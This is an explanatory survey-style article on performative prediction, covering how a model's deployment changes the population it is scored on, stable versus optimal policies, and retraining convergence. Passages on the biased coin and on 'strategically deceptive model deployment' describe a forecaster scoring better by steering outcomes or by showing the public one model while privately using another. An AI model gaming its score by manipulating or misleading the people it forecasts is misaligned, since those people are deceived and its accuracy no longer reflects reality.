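# Performative Effects: How an Agent's Choices Change the Quantity It Is Scored On

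## Scores that depend on the policy being scored

A performative effect is a change in a population, or in its outcomes, caused by the policy or prediction being scored. People usually judge a forecaster, a bank or a computer model by an average over a population, such as a credit model's mean error across all applicants or a pricing rule's mean revenue per customer. If the agent's choices change who is in the population or how its members behave, that average can improve even though the agent has become no better at handling the people it started with.

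Lending is the standard case. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning, opens with a bank whose model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises the risk further, so the model now understates the risk for the people it flagged. Applicants also react to the model. In an example from *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), a bank looks at how many credit lines a customer has open, and customers open more to improve their chances. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, regard this reaction as the harder problem. The bank could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for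 each rate, but once customers rearrange their finances to suit the model, the correlations it learned from old records stop holding.

Acting on a prediction can make it more or less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A mortality model estimates the chance that a patient will die, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A readmission model estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon return, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Judged by accuracy alone, the mortality model looks excellent and the readmission model looks poor, which is nearly the reverse of what a hospital would want. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can step in and make the prediction wrong.

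### The distribution map

In ordinary machine learning, the population a model is scored on doesn't depend on the model. A population is a probability distribution D over cases. A case z usually pairs features x, such as a borrower's income and payment history, with an outcome y, such as whether the loan was repaid. A policy is a rule for what to predict or do in each case, and θ is the set of numbers that specify the rule. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly policy θ does on case z, and the expected loss is the mean of ℓ over cases drawn from D. Training searches for the θ with the lowest expected loss on this fixed D.

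Perdomo and colleagues change one thing. They replace the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), a function that gives the distribution which results from deploying the policy θ. The natural score for a policy is then its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the policy's expected loss on the population that results from deploying it. D(θ) is the distribution that would result if someone set the policy to θ, which may differ from what past records show alongside θ. It depends only on the current policy, so deploying the same policy twice produces the same distribution both times. This is a simplification, since customers who felt cheated last year may respond differently to the same terms this year, and later work has relaxed it. The loss doesn't have to measure accuracy. For a shop, it can be negative revenue.

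The symbol θ occurs twice in that formula, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Most of the disagreements in this subject come down to whether an agent should care about both. To pull them apart, Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk, which takes two policies:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ shapes the data and θ′ gets the score. Putting the same policy in both places gives back the performative risk, so DPR(θ, θ) = PR(θ). (Izzo and colleagues write the two arguments in the opposite order.)

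A policy can be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if it is the best response to the distribution it brings about, meaning that no θ′ gives a lower value of DPR(θ_PS, θ′) than θ_PS does. Someone who deploys a stable policy, collects fresh data and retrains on it gets the same policy back. A policy is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any policy, so θ_PO minimises DPR(θ, θ), where both arguments vary together.

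Kehrenberg and colleagues draw this as a landscape. The east–west position is the policy that shapes the data, the north–south position is the policy that gets the score, and the height is the resulting loss. Performative risk is the height along the diagonal. An optimal policy is at the lowest point of the diagonal. A stable policy is a point on the diagonal that is also the lowest point of its own north–south line. In general, neither property implies the other.

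Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Checking stability only requires gathering data under the current policy and seeing whether any other policy would do better on that data, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what the population would look like under every untried policy. In *Performative Prediction*, another survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because no other policy does better on the data that a stable policy generates, even though a better policy may exist.

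### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast and on a visible feature X, which is +1 or −1. The forecaster announces a probability of heads of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast's influence, and ε is the strength of the performative effect. It is also the map's sensitivity, a bound on how far the distribution moves for a unit change in θ. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the example to lending. Heads means an applicant repays, X distinguishes two kinds of applicant, and the lender's model influences how applicants behave.

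Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. The two values of X mirror each other, so it is enough to follow X = +1. The forecaster announces q = 0.5 + θ, and the true chance of heads becomes p = 0.7 + 0.2θ. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and its expected value has two parts:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) measures the coin's own unpredictability, and even a perfect forecaster incurs it. It is largest for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands the same way. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for announcing a probability q that differs from the true probability p.

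| θ | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Unpredictability | Penalty for error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |

A forecaster who knows only the coin's original bias announces 70%, but the announcement changes the bias to 74%, so the forecast is wrong. At θ = 0.25, the forecast is 75% and the coin's actual bias is also 75%. This is the stable policy, because no other forecast does better on the coin as it behaves after that announcement.

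The honest policy does not have the lowest loss. At θ = 1/3 the forecaster says 83.3% when the true probability is 76.7%, and has a loss of 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the honest forecaster. Exaggerating lowers the loss because it pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, which makes it easier to predict. A reader's comment on the essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives the same explanation: a forecaster whose words affect the outcome can score better both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. Announcing 100% would make the coin more predictable still, but the penalty for error would outweigh the benefit.

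For general μ and ε, the stable policy is μ/(1 − ε), with performative risk 1/4 − μ²/(1 − ε)². The optimal policy is μ/(1 − 2ε), with performative risk 1/4 − μ²/(1 − 2ε). The two policies agree only when ε = 0, meaning the forecast has no effect on the coin.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a change in score into learning, which means fitting the population as it stands, and steering, which means improving one's score by changing the population. Suppose the forecaster at 75% considers moving to 83.3%. If the coin did not change, the move would raise the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. But the coin shifts in response, and the loss drops to 0.1833. The learning part raises the loss by about 0.007 and the steering part lowers it by about 0.011, so the forecaster scores better despite being less accurate.

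Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out that an institution can lower its loss further by showing the public one model and privately using another. In the coin example, it could announce 100%, which moves the true chance to 80%, and then use 80% as its private forecast. Its loss falls to 0.16, lower than any single published forecast can achieve. The private forecast is perfectly accurate, but the entire gain comes from misleading the people whose behavior it forecasts.

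### Two terms in the gradient

The gradient of the performative risk shows more exactly where the stable and optimal policies differ. A standard way to improve a policy is to compute the gradient of its loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as θ changes, and move θ the other way. Because θ enters the performative risk in two places, the gradient is a sum of two terms. One comes from changing the scored policy while the data stays fixed, and the other comes from changing the policy that shapes the data while the scored policy stays fixed. Izzo and colleagues build their method on this split.

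For the coin, working out the expected loss gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = 1/4 − 2θ′(μ + εθ) + θ′².

Differentiating with respect to θ′ and then setting θ′ = θ gives the fixed-data term, 2θ − 2(μ + εθ). Differentiating with respect to θ and making the same substitution gives the term for the policy's own effect, −2εθ.

At the stable policy, θ = 0.25, the fixed-data term is 0.5 − 2(0.2 + 0.05) = 0, so a forecaster who considers only the current data sees nothing to improve. The effect term is −2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = −0.1, so the performative risk is still falling as θ rises, and a forecaster who uses the whole gradient keeps raising θ. That forecaster stops at θ = 1/3, where the fixed-data term is about +0.133 and the effect term is about −0.133, so they cancel. The optimal forecast for this coin therefore contains a known error, which the forecaster leaves uncorrected because the coin's response to a lower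 θ would raise the risk by more than the correction reduced it.

The fixed-data term is also much easier to estimate, because an ordinary sample of current cases is enough. The effect term depends on how the population would change under a slightly different policy, and no single sample contains that information. Ordinary training methods use only the fixed-data term, often without anyone having decided to leave the effect term out.

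### From Morgenstern to the fixed point

Economists and sociologists worried about this long before machine learning existed. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would set off economic activity that changed the figures being forecast. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern saw this as a basic difference between forecasting social and natural events.

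Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, made famous the opposite case, in which a forecast makes itself true. In his imaginary example, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money to ruin the bank. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the start and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no influence on its orbit. A footnote describes the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails. Merton also noticed that the prophet will afterwards cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right all along, which is the same echo chamber that a stable policy creates.

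The formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, in a paper by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and another by Herbert Simon on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one. They and Simon concluded that a public prediction could alter events and still come true, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

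The argument can be shown on a square graph. The horizontal axis is the announced forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability of the outcome after that announcement, also from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve showing the response to every forecast starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks and stays within the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is called a fixed point because it equals the probability of the outcome once the forecaster has announced it.

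Suppose voters rally to the underdog. A candidate would get 60% of the vote after a forecast of 0% and 45% after a forecast of 100%, with the share falling linearly in between. A pollster who announces the fixed point, about 52.2%, will be right. The coin works the same way, and its fixed point is 75%.

This refutes Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but it is much less help to someone who has to make a forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) objects that finding the fixed point requires knowing the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody ever finds. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies,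 a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

There may also be no accurate forecast if people respond to forecasts discontinuously. Suppose drivers all take a road if the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, and all avoid it otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then produces a jam and any other forecast produces an empty road, so no forecast is accurate.

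Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids much of this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. On the imaginary road, a service that announced either 49.9% or 50.1%, chosen by coin toss, would see a jam half the time, which matches its average forecast. It would still fail a test fine enough to separate the two announcements. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently use samples to find predictions that pass a chosen set of statistical tests, without knowing the response curve and even if the curve jumps. The result covers cases in which forecasts change outcomes but not people's features.

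The same paper also proves that forecasts can pass all such tests and still be terrible. In an extreme version of Merton's bank, the chance of failure always becomes whatever the forecaster announces, so every announcement is accurate. Announcing 50% has a performative risk, measured as expected squared loss, of 0.25, which is the worst possible. Announcing 0% or 100% has a performative risk of zero. Performative risk therefore ranks certain failure and certain survival equally, although the depositors would prefer survival.

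### Three views of what the agent should do

On one view, the agent should take the population as given, fitting its policy to the people it finds and refitting it when they change. Perdomo and colleagues study this practice as retraining, and their main results concern when it converges to a stable policy. Its appeal is that it needs no model of how people respond and never rewards the agent for influencing them. In the coin example, it leads to 75%.

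Izzo and colleagues think this misses the point of training a model, which is to get the lowest loss after deployment. They think the agent should model its own effect and optimise through it, which for the coin means saying 83.3%. A shop can do the same when it sets a price. Suppose it has 100 customers at a price of 10 and loses 5 for each increase of 1. If it takes its number of customers as given, it will always want to charge more, and the only stable price is 30, at which nobody buys anything. If it allows for its own effect, it charges 15, keeps 75 customers and takes 1,125, compared with 1,000 at the original price. Nobody thinks this is cheating, because a shop's revenue is supposed to depend on how customers respond to prices. A forecaster's accuracy is supposed to be about the coin, so whether optimising through one's effect is sensible or misleading seems to depend on what the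 score is for.

Another view is that the agent should know its effect but gain nothing from it. Such a forecaster knows that its announcement changes the coin's probability, so it can work out at once that 75% is the forecast that will come true, without first announcing 70%, seeing the coin move to 74% and correcting itself. It has no reason to go on to 83.3%, because its score doesn't reward it for making the coin more predictable. For the coin, this gives the same answer as retraining, because only one forecast comes true. In the extreme version of Merton's bank, every forecast comes true, so an agent that gains nothing from influencing the depositors has no basis in its score for choosing which forecast to announce.

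## Taking the population as given and retraining until nothing changes

An agent that takes the population as given fits a policy to current data, deploys it and repeats. Many organisations already retrain this way because models built on old records get worse over time. Perdomo and colleagues note that practitioners tend to regard retraining as the chore of chasing a moving target. They think it deserves more credit, because under the right conditions the policy eventually stops changing.

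A bank can retrain without explaining why customers open extra credit lines or predicting how many they would open under another model, because next month's records will include whatever they did. If retraining stops changing the policy, the bank has a policy that suits its customers as they behave in response to it. Decision theorists would call this policy ratifiable, because it still looks best when the bank assumes it will use that policy.

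In the biased coin example, the true chance of heads when X = +1 is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The best forecast is that chance itself, so retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0, announcing 50%, sees heads 70% of the time and moves to θ = 0.2. Announcing 70% raises the chance to 74%, so the next θ is 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. The stable policy is θ = 0.25, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to it.

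### When retraining converges

The coin settles quickly because it reacts weakly: moving the forecast by ten percentage points moves the coin's probability by only two. To describe how strongly populations react in general, Perdomo and colleagues measure how far apart two populations are with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each population is a pile of earth spread over the possible cases, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If every borrower opens one more credit line, the distance is 1. If a tenth of borrowers open three more each, it is 0.3.

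A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of policies θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. For the coin ε is 0.2, since raising θ by 0.1 turns two tosses in every hundred from tails to heads.

The convergence theorem also depends on two numbers that describe the loss. The first, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves as θ changes. When γ is large, the loss has one clear best policy and rises steeply away from it. The second, β, is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change as either θ or the data change. When β is small, a small shift in the data changes the slope only slightly.

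Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable policy, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so this bound is 0.2, exactly the rate in the hand calculation.

The proof compares two runs of retraining, starting from arbitrary policies θ and θ′. Here G(θ) is the policy that retraining returns after θ has shaped the data.

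1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two resulting populations are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. Moving the data by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. At any given policy, the slopes on the two populations therefore differ by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. G(θ′) is the lowest point of the loss on the second population, so the slope there is zero (leaving aside policies at the edge of the allowed range). On the first population, the slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
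4. On the first population the slope is zero at G(θ), and it grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there. A point with a slope of at most βε‖θ − θ′‖ must lie within (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ).

So retraining brings any two policies closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. There can't be two stable policies, because retraining would leave both unchanged and so would not bring them closer. One does exist, because repeating a step that always shrinks distances by a fixed factor leads to a single resting point (Banach's fixed-point theorem).

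Companies usually update a large model with gradient steps on new data instead of refitting it from scratch each time. The original paper proved convergence for this method only under a stricter limit on ε. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) showed that γ/β is the threshold for gradient descent too. It also compared deploying the model after every new data point with collecting more data before each deployment. In the paper's experiments, deploying after every point generally worked better when people reacted weakly to the model, and waiting worked better when they reacted strongly.

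### How it fails

Suppose the policy is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. This is a simplified version of the road that drivers avoid when they expect a jam. A forecaster who announces 1 sees an outcome of 0 and retrains to 0. The outcome is then 1, so the forecaster retrains to 1. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each has the largest possible error. Announcing 1/2 every time gives the lowest possible squared error, 1/4, but 1/2 isn't stable either, because the outcome is then always 0 and retraining moves the forecast to 0.

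No finite ε describes this population, since even the smallest change across 1/2 flips every outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail when the response is smooth. If the outcome is 1 + 2θ and the loss is squared error, then γ/β is 1 and ε is 2. The forecast θ = −1 is stable, but a forecaster who starts at 0 moves to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

If the loss has no curvature, even a tiny response in the population can keep retraining from converging. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome y be 0.01θ, and let the loss be y times θ. Starting from θ = 1, the outcome is 0.01 and the best policy is −1. The outcome then becomes −0.01 and the best policy is 1. Retraining alternates between these two values and never reaches the stable policy, 0, because without curvature any nonzero outcome, however small, puts the best policy at one end of the range.

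If the policies lie in a bounded range, the loss is convex and the response has no jumps, a stable policy exists however strong the response is. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard even when εβ/γ is just above 1. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a task for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient method. The threshold therefore reflects the difficulty of finding a single stable policy by any method, not just by retraining.

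### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tried retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Their simulated lender predicts default by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Applicants can alter three of the ten features (how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many property loans they hold), but doing so doesn't affect whether they default. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the change, so the best choice is to shift the alterable features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the lender's weights on them. A larger ε means that the model is easier to game, and ε is also the sensitivity of the map.

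Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, the small-ε run ended close to the performatively optimal policy, while the large-ε run bounced back and forth. The researchers also tracked the loss each round at ε = 80, separating the effect of refitting from the effect of the applicants' reaction.

The theorem covered very little of this range. With the paper's settings, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the guarantee applied only to ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 qualified. For gradient steps, none of the tested values met the paper's condition, yet the steps still converged when ε was small. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary on realistic data, as worst-case conditions often are. The experiment is weaker evidence about lending, because only the records are real.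 The simulated applicants all know the lender's weights and respond immediately by the same formula.

### How far a stable policy is from the best one

Stability doesn't guarantee a low performative risk, but when the population reacts weakly the two can't be far apart. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit.

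The bound comes from comparing how much worse the optimal policy fits the stable policy's population with how much it can gain by changing that population. Let d be the distance between the two policies. The stable policy has the lowest loss on the population it produces, so by curvature the optimal policy's loss there is higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal policy shifts the population by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. Since the optimal policy can't end up with a higher loss than the stable one, this reduction must be at least as large as the initial gap, so L_zεd ≥ γd²/2. Dividing by d gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

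For the coin, L_z is 1 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance between 1/4 and 1/3 is about 0.083. In such cases, an agent that settles for a stable policy gives up little. But the bound grows with ε, and when people react strongly, a stable policy can even have the highest risk of any policy.

Sometimes the two policies are the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a travel-time forecast in which predicting a quick trip attracts more drivers, which slows traffic. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in the sun, rain adds 10, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 keeps away enough drivers to shorten the trip by a quarter of a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 38 minutes, which is how long the trip then takes. Travel time here has no randomness beyond the weather, so the forecast's error is zero and steering can't reduce it. The coin was different because it stayed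 partly unpredictable even after an accurate forecast.

### Choosing among several models at random

Jumps like the one on the road are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, and the students' actual chances jump at that level. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, deal with such jumps by letting the agent draw its model at random from a collection, or mixture. A mixture μ is stable if

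E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, θ′)] for every single policy θ′,

where θ is a random draw from μ on both sides. In words, the models have an average loss on the data they produce that no fixed model could have beaten on the same data.

Farina and Perdomo find such a mixture using no-regret algorithms, which were developed for repeated decisions against an opponent. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero, even if the opponent sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the deployed model is one such opponent, so the guarantee applies however people respond. If the agent picks uniformly at random among the T models it has deployed, the mixture falls short of stability, on average, by no more than the regret divided by T.

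Retraining is a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses if the agent fits each new model to all past data instead of just the latest batch. On the flipping outcome, a forecaster who retrains this way and starts at 1 moves to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, but the forecasts approach 1/2. A forecast drawn at random from this sequence is near 1/2 and its outcome is 1 about half the time, and no single number would have fitted those outcomes better.

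This is a weaker kind of stability than the original. In the flipping example, an agent that kept any single forecast would soon see a reason to change it. A school district using a mixture might also give different predictions to two students with identical records, depending on the draw.

The method also requires many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a method that needs far fewer deployments when the model has few parameters. After deploying a model, the agent measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Any model on the uphill side would do no better on that data, so the agent rules it out and next deploys a model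 from the middle of the remaining region. Once that region is very small, almost every possible model has been ruled out by at least one deployment, and the agent can calculate weights for a mixture of the deployed models that no other model beats by more than a small margin.

Halving the shortfall from stability at least doubles the number of deployments under the earlier method, while under the new one it adds a number roughly proportional to the number of parameters, d. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better than this in the worst case when the required accuracy is high. For a model with ten parameters, the new method needs far fewer deployments, but for one with millions, the earlier method may need fewer unless the required accuracy is extreme. Both methods also rely on the loss being convex, and the losses used to train neural networks generally are not. For one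 non-convex loss, every possible mixture misses stability by at least 1/4.

The same paper shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the new method's mixture gives a single model that is stable to the same accuracy as the mixture. The agent therefore needs to keep randomising only when people react strongly.

### Retraining under strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong reactions without randomising, assuming that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, for example, people watch a video partly because it is good and partly because the platform predicted a long watch time and displayed the video prominently. If watch time equals the video's quality plus nine times the prediction, ordinary retraining multiplies any error by nine each round, and the predictions grow without bound.

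Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, so that each round gives

new prediction = (quality + 9 × old prediction)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 18, the predictions settle at a tenth of each video's quality, and each round multiplies their distance from those values by 9/19. Suppose two videos have qualities 1 and 2 but start in the wrong order, with predictions of 2 and 1. The predictions are about 0.30 and 0.29 after three rounds. After four, they are about 0.20 and 0.24, so the better video is ranked first.

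The predictions rank the videos correctly, but their values are wrong. A video of quality 1 has a predicted watch time of 0.1 and an actual one of 1.9. Hardt acknowledges that only the order is preserved, which is enough for a platform that just ranks videos but not for a bank that sets interest rates from predicted risk. Even the order is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every video. Under Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, a video of quality 1.5 with feedback of nine would settle at 0.15, ahead of a video of quality 2 with no feedback, which would settle at about 0.105.

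Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If each round's training data is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, an idealised model with unlimited data closes a tenth of its remaining gap to human text every round. But developers usually keep their old data, which slows this down. If every round adds human and generated text in those proportions to a growing pool, shrinking the gap tenfold eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about ten billion.

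### Accurate predictions that explain nothing

The appeal of retraining rests on the idea that a policy that fits the world it creates is a good one. Perdomo's randomised forecasts, which can pass a chosen set of statistical tests, show how far to trust that idea. In a typical test, about 30% of the patients over 60 who received a forecast of about 30% must fall ill. The agent finds such forecasts by randomising over the output of an online algorithm, and the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, just as it would if nobody reacted to the forecasts. Perdomo shows that, with a suitable choice of tests, forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes that pass them are also performatively stable.

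Such forecasts can still be nearly worthless, as in the extreme version of Merton's bank. In Perdomo's example, the chance of the outcome is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. As in the road example, a forecaster can be right on average by randomising, this time between 50% and slightly more, but the performative risk is then about 0.25. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the outcome would happen 1% of the time and the risk would be 0.01.

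Retraining raises the risk here from 0.01 to 0.25, even though each step corrects an error of one percentage point. A forecaster who starts at 0% sees the outcome 1% of the time and moves to 1%, then sees it 2% of the time and moves to 2%. After fifty rounds the forecast reaches 50%, and from then on it alternates between 51% and 50%.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to both match outcomes and steer them. Squared error doesn't determine which way to steer, since announcing 100% also has a risk of 0.01. Perdomo points out that if the outcome is an illness, a loss that counted cases would determine the direction. But the agent would then be choosing forecasts for their effects and no longer for their accuracy.

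## Modelling one's own effect and optimising through it

The case for optimising through one's own effect is that performative risk measures the loss the agent will incur after deployment. Once a bank deploys a lending model, it makes or loses money on borrowers who respond to that model. A stable model does better than its rivals on borrowers as they currently behave, but the bank could never use a rival under those conditions, because switching models would change how borrowers behave.

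*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) supports this argument with an example in which retraining converges, as the theory predicts, but to the worst available policy.

### Retraining to the worst policy

The example is easiest to follow as a story about a firm. The firm invests θ in a product, which costs θ²/2, and earns θ for each unit of demand z. Demand responds to the investment, so that z = 0.75θ. The loss is cost minus earnings:

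ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − θz.

In the convergence theorem's terms, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75. θ lies between −1 and 1, and the negative half mirrors the positive half, so following a firm that starts at θ = 1 is enough. Its demand is 0.75 and its profit is 0.25. If demand stayed at 0.75, the firm's best investment would be only 0.75, so it cuts back, and demand falls too.

| Round | Investment | Profit if demand had stayed put | Actual profit |
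|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.4219 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

Each round of retraining seems to improve profit on the current data but lowers the actual profit. Investment shrinks by a quarter each time and approaches 0, the only stable policy. The performative risk at investment θ is −θ²/4, so 0 is the worst point in the range and the best points are 1 and −1.

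Retraining provably converges here because ε is below γ/β. The bound on the distance between the stable and optimal policies is 1.5, which is uninformative because no allowed policy is more than 1 away from the stable one. Widening the range of θ would increase the profit the firm gives up, to 25 if θ could go up to 10.

### When moving downhill is enough

Finding the optimal policy is much easier if the performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped), because an agent that keeps moving downhill then reaches the lowest point. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if the population satisfies a condition called mixture dominance and ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the threshold for retraining.

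Mixture dominance compares the population that responds to a policy halfway between θ and θ′ with an equal mix of the populations that respond to θ and to θ′. The condition requires that, for any fixed policy being scored, the halfway population never gives a higher loss than the mix, and likewise for any other proportions. The biased coin satisfies it with equality because its chance of heads changes linearly with θ. A lender would violate it if very strict and very lenient terms both attracted predictable borrowers while terms in between attracted unpredictable ones.

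The factor of two in the threshold comes from θ's two roles. The curvature of the performative risk is the sum of three parts:

- Changing the scored policy alone contributes at least γ.
- Changing the policy that shapes the data contributes at least zero, which is what mixture dominance guarantees.
- The interaction between the two roles can subtract up to 2εβ. Moving the shaping policy by one unit moves the data by up to ε, which changes the slope for the scored policy by up to εβ, and this counts twice because both roles change together.

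The total is at least γ − 2εβ. For the firm, this lower bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is exactly the curvature of the concave function −θ²/4. The threshold therefore can't be loosened for populations in general.

This condition can be loosened for location-scale families, in which the policy only shifts or stretches a fixed population by amounts linear in θ. The simulated loan applicants are an example, since they all shift their features by the same multiple of the lender's weights. If the loss also curves upward as the data move, as squared error does, the policy's effect on the data adds curvature. In the simplest case, the outcome is εθ plus noise and the loss is half the squared error of predicting θ. The added curvature is then ε², and the total curvature is 1 − 2ε + ε², or (1 − ε)², which is never negative however strongly the population reacts.

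In the earlier example where the outcome was 1 + 2θ, retraining from 0 diverged. The performative risk there is (1 + θ)², so an agent that moves downhill on it from 0 reaches the best forecast, −1. The firm doesn't get this benefit, even though its demand also shifts linearly, because its loss is linear in demand and adds no curvature.

### Finding out which way is downhill

An agent can estimate the slope of the performative risk by deploying slightly different policies and comparing the results. With θ = 0.25, a forecaster of the coin could try 0.24 and 0.26, which have performative risks of 0.18856 and 0.18656. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of −0.1, so the forecaster raises θ a little and repeats until the slope reaches zero, at θ = 1/3. For a model with many parameters, the agent changes all of them at once in a random direction, records the loss, and averages over many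 directions.

The method needs no theory of how people respond, but it does need many samples. The loss on a single toss varies so much that estimating that difference of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.001 would take nearly 190,000 tosses. In general, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters grows as d²/Δ².

Miller and colleagues propose a cheaper method in two stages, which they analyse for populations that shift linearly:

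1. Deploy a series of randomly chosen policies and record the data that each one produces.
2. Fit a linear regression of the data on the policies. The fitted coefficients estimate how far the population shifts per unit of θ.
3. Deploy the policy θ = 0 repeatedly, to collect cases without any performative shift.
4. For each candidate policy, shift those cases by the estimated amount on a computer and calculate the average loss. Choose the policy with the lowest result.

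A forecaster of the coin could do something similar by announcing 50% for a while and then 100%. The chance of heads would rise from 70% to 80%, which gives ε = 0.2, and the forecaster could calculate the rest. When cases have about as many features as the model has parameters, the number of samples grows only as d/Δ. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters (d = 10) and a target of Δ = 0.01 would need about a thousand samples instead of a million. This reduction depends on having the right form for the response, and errors in the estimated response carry over into the chosen policy.

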